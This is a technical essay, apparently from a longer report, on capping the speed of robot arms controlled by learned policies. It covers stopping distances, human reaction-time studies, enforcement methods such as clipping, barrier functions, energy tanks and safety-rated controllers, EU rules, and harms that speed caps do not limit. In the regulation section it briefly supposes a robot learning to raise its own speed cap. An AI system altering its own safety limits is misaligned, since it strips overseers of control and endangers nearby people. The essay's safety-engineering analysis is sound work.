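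| Total | 47 cm | 88 cm |

Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed roughly halves the distance. At 0.25 m/s, the robot's travel accounts for only 3 of the 47 cm, while the person's travel accounts for more than half. The robot's speed affects the person's share only through the braking time and doesn't affect the 20 cm of allowances, so the formula still requires 36 cm as the robot's speed approaches zero.

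*How Snappy Is Your Robot?* (2020), a blog post by Veo Robotics, which sold monitoring systems for shared workspaces, also points out that a minimum distance is needed even at zero robot speed. Its example distance is 91 cm for a robot moving at 2 m/s with a controller delay of 50 milliseconds. The post is mainly about the delay, which matters more the faster the robot moves. In the table's example, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 18.5 cm at 0.25 m/s and 26 cm at 1.0 m/s. The company had a commercial interest in fast controllers, but the arithmetic supports the post's emphasis on delay. For an arm already limited to 250 mm/s, halving the response time shortens the distance by about 9 cm, while halving the speed again shortens it by less than 6 cm.

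### Speed limits based on braking

An engineer can also start from the available space and calculate the highest speed that lets the robot stop within it:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the same automatic stop, 20 cm of free space permits a speed of 1.0 m/s, and 5 cm permits 0.37 m/s. Some arms have a setting for this kind of limit. According to Universal Robots' *Robot Limits*, an integrator can specify a maximum stopping time, for example 300 milliseconds, or a maximum distance that the tool or elbow may travel while stopping. The controller then restricts the arm's speed so that it can stop within that limit. The Mitsubishi manual describes separate speed limits for each direction, so an arm can move slowly towards the side where people stand and faster towards a fence.

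Joseph and colleagues built a controller for the Panda that recalculates each joint's speed limit as a person approaches. It divides the person's distance by 1.6 m/s to get the shortest time until they could arrive, subtracts 31 milliseconds for the sensor and controller, and permits only speeds from which the joint can stop in the time that remains. With the published limits, the shoulder joint may turn at about 1.6 radians per second when the person is 40 cm away and 0.67 when they are 20 cm away. Within about 6 cm, it must stand still. In their test, the arm followed a straight path at up to 0.6 m/s. It did not need to slow down for a person a little under 40 cm away, but did once the gap fell below 20 cm.

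The controller measures distance to the edge of a circle around the arm's whole workspace, so the arm cannot reduce that distance while braking. This simplifies the calculation, but a worker at the same bench would be inside the circle, so the arm would never move. The test used a consumer depth camera, and a slower or less reliable sensor would need a larger margin.

### How fast people react to a wrong movement

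The one-second reaction time used above was an assumption. In the 1980s, several research groups measured how people respond when a slow industrial arm does something unexpected. The speed limit for teaching a robot was unsettled at the time. The American robot standard and a proposed international one allowed 25 cm/s, while Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, proposed about 15 cm/s and Japanese guidance recommended 14 cm/s.

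The Japanese figure came from an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues (1984), described in Helander and Karwan's *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (1987). Each participant pressed a button to raise the arm, but the arm came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button, and they had to let go to stop it. The average reaction took 0.53 seconds. Adding two standard deviations to cover slower reactions gave 1.42 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels almost 20 cm. A programmer's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the arm, so 14 cm/s would just protect someone 20 cm away. At 25 cm/s, the arm would travel 35 cm and could hit the programmer even from 30 cm away.

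Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, judged the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary" and called for more research on the choice of speed. They ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. Each watched a robot arm move back and forth to the same target 20 to 30 times, at 15, 25, 35 or 45 cm/s. Three times, at random, the arm overshot the target and the man had to hit a large button.

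At 15 cm/s the arm overran by 6 cm on average, and at 45 cm/s by 10.9 cm. Tripling the speed didn't double the overrun because the men noticed the faster movement sooner. Their reaction time fell from about 400 milliseconds at 15 cm/s to about 310 at 25 cm/s and 250 at 45 cm/s. When a person has to trigger the stop, lowering a speed cap therefore helps somewhat less than the stopping-distance formula suggests, since a slow wrong movement is harder to see.

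These men had practised, were watching the arm and knew where it was supposed to stop. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) tested five students and four industrial workers under worse conditions. The overrun was larger at higher speeds, when participants had a more demanding task to do at the same time, when the movement began at the edge of their vision, and when the light was very dim (10 lux). Increasing the light beyond 100 lux made no difference. Beauchamp concluded that 17 cm/s was a better maximum than 25 cm/s near robots without an enabling device, again assuming that people keep their faces 20 to 30 cm away.

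The person also needs time to reach the button. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed only the hand's movement from a touch pad to a stop button on the same hand-held control box. This took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. A robot moving at 250 mm/s travels another 3 to 4 cm in that time. For someone packing boxes, the nearest stop button may be on a wall, and reaching it could easily take longer than noticing the problem.

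The evidence is limited. Beauchamp and Stobbe (1995), in *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications*, found only 11 experimental studies of people working with robots, and the ones described here had about a dozen participants at most. Reaction times from these experiments still allow a rough check on the 250 mm/s cap. The table uses them to give the highest speed at which an arm that brakes at 5 m/s² would stop before reaching a person.

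| Starting gap | Automatic stop (0.1 s) | Prepared observer (0.31 s) | Average surprised operator (0.53 s) | Slow surprised operator (1.42 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 370 mm/s | 150 mm/s | 90 mm/s | 35 mm/s |
| 20 cm | 1,000 mm/s | 550 mm/s | 350 mm/s | 140 mm/s |
| 30 cm | 1,300 mm/s | 770 mm/s | 520 mm/s | 210 mm/s |

At 250 mm/s, an average operator can stop the arm from 20 cm away, but a slow operator cannot stop it even from 30 cm. All the figures for human operators assume that the operator has a stop control ready.

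### Failing to notice at all

Reaction times don't account for people who fail to react. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggested that the main problem may be whether people absorbed in technical work notice an unexpected movement at all. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* therefore counted how often nine men failed to respond and measured how far the arm overran.

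Helander and colleagues modelled this as a problem of telling a signal from noise. An ideal observer presses the stop button only if what they see is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one, where

β = g (1 − p)/p

Here p is the proportion of movements that are dangerous, and g compares how bad it is to stop the robot needlessly with how bad it is to miss a danger. In the pilot experiment, about 3 movements in 25 were dangerous, so (1 − p)/p was about 7. If one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, the ratio is 9,999, and the observer needs far stronger evidence before stopping the robot. People adjust less than the theory recommends, according to Helander and Karwan, but pressure to keep a production line moving also makes them more reluctant to stop the robot.

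This is a problem for anyone who relies on a bystander to stop a learned robot. As the policy improves, its dangerous movements become rarer and people will be less ready for them. The men in the pilot also saw the same movement every time, whereas a policy's normal movements vary, so a bystander may mistake a lunge for a new way of reaching for a box.

### Slow robots let people come closer

A slow robot may encourage people to stand closer to it. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked people to stand as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s and 1.3 cm when it moved at 14 cm/s. The faster arm would have taken about 0.42 seconds to cover the gap, and the slower one about 0.09 seconds. People stood so much closer to the slower arm that they had less time to react to it than to the faster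 one.

Helander and Karwan warn that the participants were students in a laboratory, who may have felt encouraged to judge the robot safe. Few people would stand 1.3 cm from a machine that had already surprised them. But any estimate of the time a speed cap provides should use the distance people keep once they are used to the slow robot, which may be much smaller than the distance they keep at first.

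### Startle and sudden movements

Surprise can also make people move involuntarily. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, had 29 people answer a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm then approached at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another, stopping between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet. Two observers searched the videos for signs of startle and surprise, including jerked shoulders, evasive movements of the head or trunk, and freezing. In the faster set, the quickest approaches also ended closest to the person, so those trials alone cannot separate the effects of speed and distance.

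The team used the results to estimate how often people make involuntary movements at each combination of speed and distance, and built a controller that slows the arm to keep the estimate below a chosen level. In a first test with eleven people, it prevented involuntary movements in five cases out of six. A flinch can move a hand into the arm's path, and someone who freezes does not step away, so lower speed would improve safety by startling fewer people, in addition to giving more time to react and stop.

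People's unease also rises with speed, though only slightly over the range tested in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025). In that study, 56 people sorted objects beside a simulated arm in virtual reality. As the arm's speed rose from 60 to 180 degrees per second, average surprise ratings rose from 1.19 to 1.65 on a six-point scale, and fear rose almost identically. The arm's speed had no significant effect on how fast people moved their hands. *A Comparison of the Psychological Effects of Robot Motion* (2023) found that a robot's motion raised anxiety similarly in physical and virtual settings but affected mental workload much less in virtual reality. The low fear ratings may therefore carry over to real arms better than the workload results. However, the simulated arm was doing ordinary work, so the ratings do not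 show how people would respond to a lunge.

### When a person cannot step away

Someone walking at 1.6 m/s moves more than six times as fast as an arm capped at 250 mm/s, so they can easily get out of its way if they have seen it coming and have room behind them. A low cap works well under these conditions, but several ordinary situations don't meet them.

Helander and Karwan's model treats a person facing away from the arm as unable to perceive its movement, so their reaction time has no upper limit and no speed above zero is low enough for them to react in time. They might hear the arm, but not reliably in a noisy factory. A person between the arm and a wall may see the arm coming but have no room to move away.

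The experiments above tested adults, so they did not measure reaction times for three-year-olds. A child may also run towards the robot. If the person approaches at 3 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, their share of the protective separation distance rises from 24 to 45 cm for a robot moving at 250 mm/s.

If the arm starts 5 cm away, it arrives in 0.2 seconds at 250 mm/s, sooner than even the prepared men in the pilot reacted. The automatic stop in the first example needs only 3 cm, so it would still work if its sensor can detect a hand that close to the arm.

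A hand already inside the gripper has even less room. If a gripper finger is 2 cm from the hand and closes at 50 mm/s, it makes contact after 0.4 seconds, before the average surprised operator would react. To allow for the slow operator's reaction time of 1.42 seconds, the gripper would have to close at no more than 14 mm/s. A cap on tool speed may not limit this movement, because a gripper can close while the arm holds the tool centre point still. The gripper therefore needs its own limits on closing speed and force.

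## How a cap is enforced on a learned policy

A learned policy's output passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the motors, and an engineer can place a speed cap at almost any of them. The cap's location affects the arm's motion most when the policy outputs something absurd, such as the earlier example of a target position that jumps 40 cm in a twentieth of a second, which implies a speed of 8 m/s.

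### Penalties during training

The earliest place for a cap is the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program can subtract points whenever the robot exceeds a limit. But the penalty applies only during training, so it can't stop the finished network from outputting the 40 cm jump.

Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, measured how well penalties work. The task was to move the seven joints of a simulated KUKA arm as fast as possible without breaking position or speed limits. A "hard" penalty cancelled the reward for any step that broke a limit, while a "soft" penalty began reducing the reward once a joint passed half of a limit. Kiemel compared both with a method that enforces the limits, running 1,000 five-second movements for each. These are the results at 240 decisions per second,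 with speeds as a share of the limit:

| Method | Average speed | Highest speed | Runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | 0.51 | 0.90 | 8.0% |
| Hard penalty | 0.71 | 1.56 | 52.7% |
| Enforced limits | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0% |

Judging by the highest speeds, the soft penalty failed only on position limits in this test. At 20 decisions per second, however, it let a joint reach 1.14 times the speed limit. Both penalties also made the arm slower on average than the enforced limits did, and neither guaranteed that the arm would stay within its limits.

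### Limits built into the output

Kiemel's enforced limits work by changing what the network's output means. The network outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each joint. Before each step, the controller calculates the lowest and highest accelerations, a_min and a_max, that still leave the joint a way to respect its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk in every later step. It then applies

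a = a_min + ½ (1 + output) (a_max − a_min)

Suppose a joint is close to its speed limit and its permitted acceleration ranges from −5 to +1 rad/s². A policy output of 1 gives +1 rad/s² and an output of −1 gives −5 rad/s². Every output gives a permitted motion, so the policy can at worst move in the wrong direction at the highest permitted speed.

This guarantee covers the setpoints, which are the positions and speeds that the software sends to the joint controllers. Kiemel assumes that the joints follow them accurately, but they may not if the arm hits something or a motor lacks the torque. The method also has to be used during training, so an engineer who buys a finished vision-language-action model that outputs gripper positions cannot simply reinterpret them as accelerations.

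### Clipping and time scaling

The simplest way to cap a finished policy is clipping, in which software reduces any command above the limit to the limit. With a limit of 250 mm/s, a command of 8 m/s becomes 250 mm/s. Clipping keeps any number the policy outputs within the limit, but a failed calculation can produce a special "not a number" value. Checking whether that value exceeds the limit always gives "false", so software that clips only when the check is true lets the value through.

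Clipping can also change the route. Suppose a policy commands a two-joint arm to turn its shoulder by 1.0 radian and its elbow by 0.4 radians in one second, and an engineer has capped both joints at 0.5 radians per second. Clipping slows the shoulder and leaves the elbow alone. Time scaling slows both joints by the same factor,

s = min(1, cap / speed of the fastest joint) = 0.5

The table gives the angles, in radians, that each joint has turned through.

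| Time | Shoulder, clipped | Elbow, clipped | Shoulder, time-scaled | Elbow, time-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 s | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Both arms reach the same posture after two seconds. But halfway through, the clipped elbow is 0.2 radians ahead of where it should be for that shoulder angle. With a 40 cm forearm, this puts the tool 8 cm from the corresponding point on the intended path. If that path only just cleared the edge of a box, the clipped arm may hit it at a speed the cap permits.

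Time scaling also works for a cap on tool speed, because tool speed is proportional to the joint speeds. If the upper arm is also 40 cm long and the elbow starts at a right angle, the commanded motion begins with a tool speed of 690 mm/s. Multiplying both joint speeds by 0.36 reduces this to 250 mm/s. Running a whole motion at half speed also cuts its accelerations to a quarter. The scaling factor s has to change gradually, because a sudden drop in s means sudden braking.

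The controller can preserve a path only if it knows the path in advance. An action chunk provides one, but when a policy outputs a single command at a time, the controller can preserve only the direction of the next step. Time scaling also does not correct a bad path. If the policy sends the arm to a wrong target 40 cm away, the arm still follows the same wrong path, but takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.05.

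### When the arm falls behind its targets

If a policy outputs target positions, a cap can also make the arm lag behind them and keep moving after the policy has in effect stopped. Suppose the targets advance at 500 mm/s while the cap holds the arm to 250 mm/s. The arm falls another 25 cm behind every second. If the targets stop after two seconds, an arm that works through them in order is 50 cm behind and keeps moving for two more seconds.

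If the controller moves a speed-capped arm straight toward the policy's latest target, the arm cuts the corners of the intended path. For example, a policy might output targets that lift the gripper, carry it over the wall of a box and lower it inside. By the time the arm starts to rise, the latest target may already be inside the box, and the straight line to it runs through the wall.

The gap between the arm and its target can also produce force. Many learned robots use compliant control, in which the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its target. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a 20 cm gap pulls the arm forward with 100 N. If somebody's hand blocks the arm, the speed cap does not reduce that push. If the cap rises while the gap is still large, the arm surges toward the target.

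An engineer can limit how far ahead of the arm the target may be. With the same stiffness, a maximum lead of 2 cm limits the pull to 10 N. The controller can also read the targets more slowly, which is time scaling again, or discard the old targets and have the policy compute new ones from the arm's actual position. If it discards them, the policy may receive observations unlike its training data. A later section covers the effects on task success.

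Switching to speed commands removes the backlog. Kiemel notes that a speed command is easy to cap, but that the implied acceleration has no bound if the command jumps from one step to the next.

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter takes the policy's command and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a constraint. Zanella and colleagues, in their 2026 review, count control barrier functions among the most popular ways to build one. The engineer defines a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive as long as the state is safe. At each step, the filter then chooses the command u closest to the policy's command u_p:

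minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

The constraint lets h shrink quickly when the robot is far from the limit and only slowly when it is close. For a speed cap, h is v_max − v. If u is the tool's acceleration along its direction of motion, the constraint becomes

u ≤ α (v_max − v)

With a cap of 0.25 m/s, a current speed of 0.20 m/s and α = 10 per second, the filter reduces a commanded acceleration of 5 m/s² to 0.5 m/s². At the cap, it permits no further acceleration. The speed therefore approaches the cap without crossing it, however large an acceleration the policy commands.

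That result depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves in response to commands, and on accurate measurements of its state. If an unexpected load or a push adds an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² that the model leaves out, the speed settles where α (v_max − v) + 0.5 = 0, at 0.30 m/s, which is a fifth above the cap.

A filter with several constraints can also reach a point where no command satisfies them all. In a survey of earlier work, Kiemel notes that common filters of this kind do not ensure that a permitted command will exist at the next step. The engineer therefore needs a fallback, such as braking.

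*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot touches, grips or slides along something, and that a single barrier function often does not stay valid across these changes. If a policy inserts parts or wipes surfaces, a filter designed for free motion may therefore fail when contact begins.

Kiemel's thesis also tests a filter that checks whether the robot can still stop. Before executing a command, the software simulates it, followed by braking to a standstill. If the simulation predicts a collision, the robot instead brakes along a path that the software checked one step earlier. Kiemel fed the filter random commands, which approximate a very bad policy, in 900 simulated episodes of eight seconds. At its closest, a single arm was 0.93 cm from an obstacle, slightly less than the chosen safety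 distance of 1 cm, and the filter replaced 12.9 per cent of its commands. With a trained policy, it replaced 1.6 per cent. The guarantee against collisions requires a firmly mounted robot and stationary obstacles, so it does not extend to people.

### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a running count of how much more energy the motors may put into the arm. The software starts with a budget of E joules and, at each step, subtracts the work the motors have done, which is torque times the change in joint angle. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops the motors from adding more energy. It uses the commanded torques and the measured joint positions, and it needs no model of the robot's mass.

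If the arm starts from rest and nobody pushes it, its kinetic energy cannot exceed E, apart from any energy it gains by falling. A moving mass m can then go no faster than √(2E/m). For the Panda's 5.545 kg, a budget of 0.17 J corresponds to 250 mm/s. A tank therefore caps speed indirectly, and the cap is lower when the moving mass is larger.

Benzi and colleagues built a filter of this kind in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*. It multiplies the whole commanded force by one factor, so the direction stays the same, and it adds energy to the tank when the arm returns energy by braking. In a simulation of a seven-joint KUKA arm, the energy limit was 1.6 J when the nearest body part was the chest and 2.5 J when it was the shoulder. In both phases, the arm exceeded the corresponding speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s while staying within the energy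 limits.

At least part of the extra speed comes from a higher force limit rather than from the tank. For the chest, the speed limit is based on the 140 N limit for sustained pressing, which corresponds to 0.39 J in the collision model. The 1.6 J limit corresponds to 280 N, the limit for a brief impact, which is twice as high.

Late in the simulated movement, the filter slowed the tool below 0.37 m/s because the arm's posture and the motion of its other joints had already brought the arm's kinetic energy to 2.5 J. A cap on tool speed alone would have let the arm exceed the energy limit. The simulation raised this limit during the movement but never lowered it. Lowering it is harder because an arm may already have more energy than the new limit allows and must first lose the excess.

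In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) combined an energy tank with reinforcement learning. They took a door-opening policy that other researchers had trained for a simulated Panda arm, and set the tank's budget to the most energy the policy used in any of 100 normal episodes. When they disturbed the arm with an outside force, the policy without a tank kept using energy, while the tank cut off the policy that had one. An empty tank can therefore also signal that the task is not going normally.

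In a second experiment, the team trained policies to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, repeating the training with five random seeds. When they trained with the tank, an episode ended as soon as the energy ran out. Policies trained with and without the tank converged to about the same final score, nearly 2,500, but those without it used up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The tank slowed learning because it kept interrupting the policy's exploration.

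This result is encouraging for training on real hardware, but it does not show that the budget would protect a person. The tank in these experiments is not refilled when the robot brakes, so its budget has to cover the whole task. The Panda would use up a 1.6 J budget in about nine starts from rest to 250 mm/s, even without friction or lifting. But if the budget is large enough for a long task, the policy can use most of it in a single lunge. Zanella and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that a tank with a very large budget still satisfies the formal stability proof while allowing dangerous motion. They add that an arm can be hazardous within its energy limit if it releases the energy very quickly, so some researchers also limit power.

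When the tank is empty, the software in the basic version sets the commanded torque to zero. This does not brake the arm, so a moving arm coasts, and a raised arm may fall unless something else supports its weight.

### Filters that are themselves learned

The filter can also be a neural network. In their Chalmers master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) trained a network to estimate the collision risk of each command from a policy that they left unchanged. Their software passes low-risk commands, adjusts moderately risky ones and switches to a recovery policy when the risk is high.

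In simulations of a Panda reaching past an obstacle, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 70 per cent to zero. In two maze-navigation tasks, it fell only from 58.7 to 29.0 per cent and from 65.3 to 41.3 per cent. Zero collisions in 100 Panda episodes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, by the bound in the first section. A learned filter may catch hazards that a speed cap ignores, but it cannot guarantee protection against the worst command, because it can misjudge an unfamiliar scene just as the policy can.

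### The safety-rated controller

The methods described so far usually run as ordinary software, where a crash or a programming error can disable the cap. The last place to enforce a cap is the safety-rated controller, which can stop the motors regardless of what the other software commands. It typically has two channels that each calculate the arm's speed from joint sensors. If either channel detects a speed above the limit, or if the two disagree, the controller stops the arm.

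If the 8 m/s command gets through every earlier layer, the arm begins to accelerate and the safety-rated controller stops it once it crosses the limit. The arm can therefore briefly exceed the limit. At an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a detection delay of 20 milliseconds, an arm with a 250 mm/s limit reaches 350 mm/s before it starts to brake.

Manufacturers can allow for such overshoot by keeping normal motion well below the limit, which makes the robot slower. In *Setting safety speed*, an undated thread on the Universal Robots forum, a user set a UR10 arm's speed limit to 350 mm/s and found that the arm moved no faster than 200 mm/s. According to a reply, the controller always subtracts a margin, which was 150 mm/s in this case. The user's customer, a car factory, required a limit of 250 mm/s, which left only 100 mm/s for normal motion.

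To run at 250 mm/s, the user would have had to set the limit, and therefore the guaranteed maximum, to 400 mm/s. At that speed, the collision model gives 1.6 times the peak force at 250 mm/s. Another user replied that no standard required 250 mm/s and suggested measuring the collision forces instead. The second user may be right about the standard, but the first had already signed an agreement with the factory. A fixed margin takes the largest share of low speed limits, since the same 150 mm/s is only 15 per cent of a 1,000 mm/s limit.

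### What performance level d means

Engineers rate a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, performance level d corresponds to an average of one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 makes level d the default for the reduced-speed function. A designer can choose a different level only after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

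At the weakest end of level d, a safety function could fail about once per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year accumulates four million hours, so it could have about four such failures a year. This rate excludes some errors, such as incorrect settings. If a technician enters 2,500 mm/s instead of 250 mm/s, a level d function that works perfectly will enforce the wrong limit.

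A neural network policy is unlikely to get such a rating through testing alone. By the rule of three used earlier, showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years for a single robot. Retraining the policy would raise the question of whether the earlier hours still count. Keeping the cap separate from the policy avoids this problem, because the developer can replace the policy without reassessing the function that limits the robot's speed.

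Keeping the speed monitor independent of the policy makes it rare for both to fail at once. Suppose a policy lunges once every 1,000 hours, the monitor fails once every million hours, and a daily self-test finds the fault after 12 hours on average. The monitor is then down for about 12 millionths of the time, so an uncapped lunge occurs about once in 80 million hours. This calculation is valid only if the two failures have separate causes. If one computer runs both the policy and the cap, a single memory fault could trigger a lunge and disable the cap, and uncapped lunges would then occur as often as that fault.

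To be independent of the policy, the cap needs its own processor and its own measurement of speed, and the policy's computer must not be able to change the limit. A cap that uses the policy's camera image to decide how fast the arm may move can fail at the same time as the policy.

### Parts of the robot that the cap misses

A safety-rated cap covers only the points its designers chose. Universal Robots provides separate limits for tool speed, elbow speed and momentum, and applies the tool limit at the mounting flange and at two tool positions the user defines. If an integrator sets only the tool speed limit, the elbow can still move faster than that limit. The far end of a long object in the gripper can also exceed the cap if it extends past every monitored point, as a fingertip can when the tool centre point is set wrongly. The integrator has to set the limits for the longest object the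 robot can pick up.

An arm on a moving base poses a similar problem, because the arm's controller normally measures speed relative to its own mounting. Turning is the easiest motion to overlook. A base that rotates at 0.5 radians per second adds 500 mm/s to a tool held 1 m from its centre, even if the arm's joints are still. The integrator can divide the permitted speed between arm and base, for example 100 mm/s for the arm and 150 mm/s for the base, but then the arm is held to less than half the permitted speed even when the robot is parked. Some arms can switch between two sets of limits. The Universal Robots controller has a reduced mode that an external signal can trigger, so a base with a suitable safety-rated output could impose the lower limits whenever its wheels turn.

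### Machine learning in the safety function

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Its strictest assessment rules cover safety components whose behaviour wholly or partly evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Even a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard cannot certify such a component alone. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must take part in the assessment.

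An arm that combines a learned policy with a conventional speed monitor avoids this requirement if the policy performs no safety function. A learning system does perform a safety function if the manufacturer relies on it to detect people and lower the cap. The regulation's term is "self-evolving behaviour", and it is debatable whether this covers a network that the manufacturer trained once and froze before sale.

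The regulation also has design rules that affect a speed cap. The manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions as part of the risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine's learning may change its settings in ways that could create a hazard. A robot that learned to raise its speed cap beyond the assessed limit would break this rule. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.

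ISO 10218 was harmonised under the old directive, so manufacturers who plan to sell robots after 20 January 2027 need to check whether the EU has also listed it under the new regulation.

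## Harm that a speed cap does not limit

The argument for capping a controller that nobody can predict has four premises:

- A robot does harm through its motion.
- The harm grows with speed.
- The cap holds whatever the policy commands.
- The engineer has set the limit low enough for the people nearby.

If all four are true, nobody needs to predict what the policy will do, because even its worst movement will do only mild harm. They are close enough to true when a light, fixed arm swings into someone's shoulder in open space. They are harder to defend when the robot handles knives or hot soup, and harder still when it stands on two legs.

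### Harm without a dangerous movement

Suppose a cleaning robot fetches the wrong bottle and pours an acid descaler into a bucket that contains bleach. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. The amount of gas depends on how much of each liquid is in the bucket, so pouring slowly produces as much gas as pouring quickly.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, presented ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that includes many hazards of this kind. They built it partly from the injury reports of American emergency departments. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Another of the paper's examples is the danger of handing a child a hot cup of coffee. A robot limited to 50 mm/s could still hand a child the pill or the coffee.

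A robot can also do harm by standing still. If it is parked in a doorway when a fire starts and its speed is capped at 250 mm/s, it needs four seconds to move one metre out of the way.

Slowing a robot as it pours a chemical or hands over a medicine gives people longer to step in, but this helps only if somebody is watching and recognises the mistake. Such a mistake is harder to spot than a lunge, because pouring from the wrong bottle looks just like pouring from the right one. The claim that a speed cap limits harm is therefore easier to defend if it covers only people whom the robot strikes or squeezes. For chemicals and medicines, it is more useful to limit the robot's tasks, either by forbidding it to handle them or by having the owner lock them away.

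### Harm at low speed

Even if a robot arm closes on a hand slowly, its motors can keep pushing once the hand is trapped. The large joints of the Panda arm can each deliver 87 N·m of torque, which produces a force of 174 N half a metre from the joint. This exceeds the 140 N limit for a trapped hand.

Low speed does help here indirectly. With the collision model's stiffness for a hand, the force reaches 140 N once the arm has moved just under 2 mm past first contact. That takes 7.5 milliseconds at 250 mm/s and about 190 milliseconds at 10 mm/s, which is long enough for many controllers to detect the contact and stop. A low speed therefore makes a force limit workable but cannot replace one. Low speed also slows the release, since an arm held to 10 mm/s takes five seconds to back away 5 cm.

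Slowing a blade gives an attentive adult time to pull away, but no useful speed makes contact with it harmless, because the edge concentrates even a small force on a tiny area. A force of 65 N, the limit for the face, produces a pressure of 0.65 N/mm² when spread over 1 cm². If a blade touches the skin along 10 mm of an edge 0.01 mm wide, a push of only 5 N produces 50 N/mm², nearly 80 times as much.

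In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat hazardous tools separately. They use ISO/TS 15066 to sort unsafe robot actions into three classes. "Critical" actions, the most serious, bring a hazardous tool too close to a person, so the limit is a distance. "Dangerous" actions exceed a speed limit for the tool or for an object the robot is moving. "Risky" actions involve contact with something the robot must not touch. The classification is the team's own, and a speed limit defines only one of its three classes. For a knife, the useful limits are on whether the robot may hold it and how close to people it may do so.

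**Hot liquid.** A robot can tip a mug of hot coffee over somebody without exceeding a cap on tool speed. If the wrist turns about the tool centre point, the tool speed stays at zero however fast the wrist turns. The severity of the burn depends mainly on the liquid's temperature and volume and on how long it stays on the skin. A limit on tilt would help, as would a lid or a rule against carrying open containers of hot liquid near people. An acceleration limit matters too, because a sudden stop can slosh coffee over the rim of a full mug.

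A speed cap does not limit the energy a load gains when the robot drops it. A 2 kg object moving at 250 mm/s has 0.06 joules of kinetic energy. If the gripper releases it 1 m above somebody's foot, it lands at 4.4 m/s with about 20 joules. Huang and colleagues justify their speed limit partly by saying that excessive speed can cause vibration and make the robot drop things, so a cap may make drops rarer. Protecting people from dropped loads also requires limits on payload and carrying height, and a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails.

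A person can be hurt by running into the robot, even if the arm is stationary. For a face that hits a stationary Panda at 3 m/s, the collision model gives a force of about 1,290 N, compared with about 1,390 N if the arm is also moving towards the person at 250 mm/s. Both forces are far beyond the range in which the model's stiffness values are reliable, but stopping the arm completely would clearly make little difference. A robot arm is also harder to avoid than a fixed obstacle such as a lamp post, because it may not be where people expect it. Padding would help more than stopping the arm, and so would a workspace limit that keeps the arm folded away from walkways.

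### Which unsafe successes depend on speed

Learned policies often finish a task but do something unsafe on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 24 vision-language-action policies in two simulators already used to rank such policies. The simulators were LIBERO, where a Panda arm works at a table, and RoboCasa-365, where a Panda arm on a mobile base works in a kitchen. For each episode, software checked up to eight safety requirements, leaving out any that conflicted with the task. For example, a robot has to tilt a wine bottle to put it in a rack, so the limit on tilt did not apply to that task.

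Fifteen of the policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of their LIBERO episodes, but each broke at least one requirement in 18 to 28 per cent of them. In the kitchen, each policy broke at least one requirement in 38 to 56 per cent of its successful episodes. Greater skill did not make the robot safer. Among five policies the team compared on the same kitchen episodes, the success rate ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 per cent.

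None of the eight requirements limits speed, and the scenes contain no people. The team didn't test the policies at different speeds, so the last column of this table is an inference from the physics. The percentages are shares of the episodes to which each requirement applied, and the durations are medians of the longest unbroken violation in an episode.

| Requirement | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 | Duration (LIBERO / RoboCasa-365) | Likely effect of slowing down |
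|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact force above 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% | 0.05 s / 0.2 s | Large for impacts, small for pressing |
| No other object moved more than 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% | 2.1 s / 2.4 s | Small, since a slow push also moves it |
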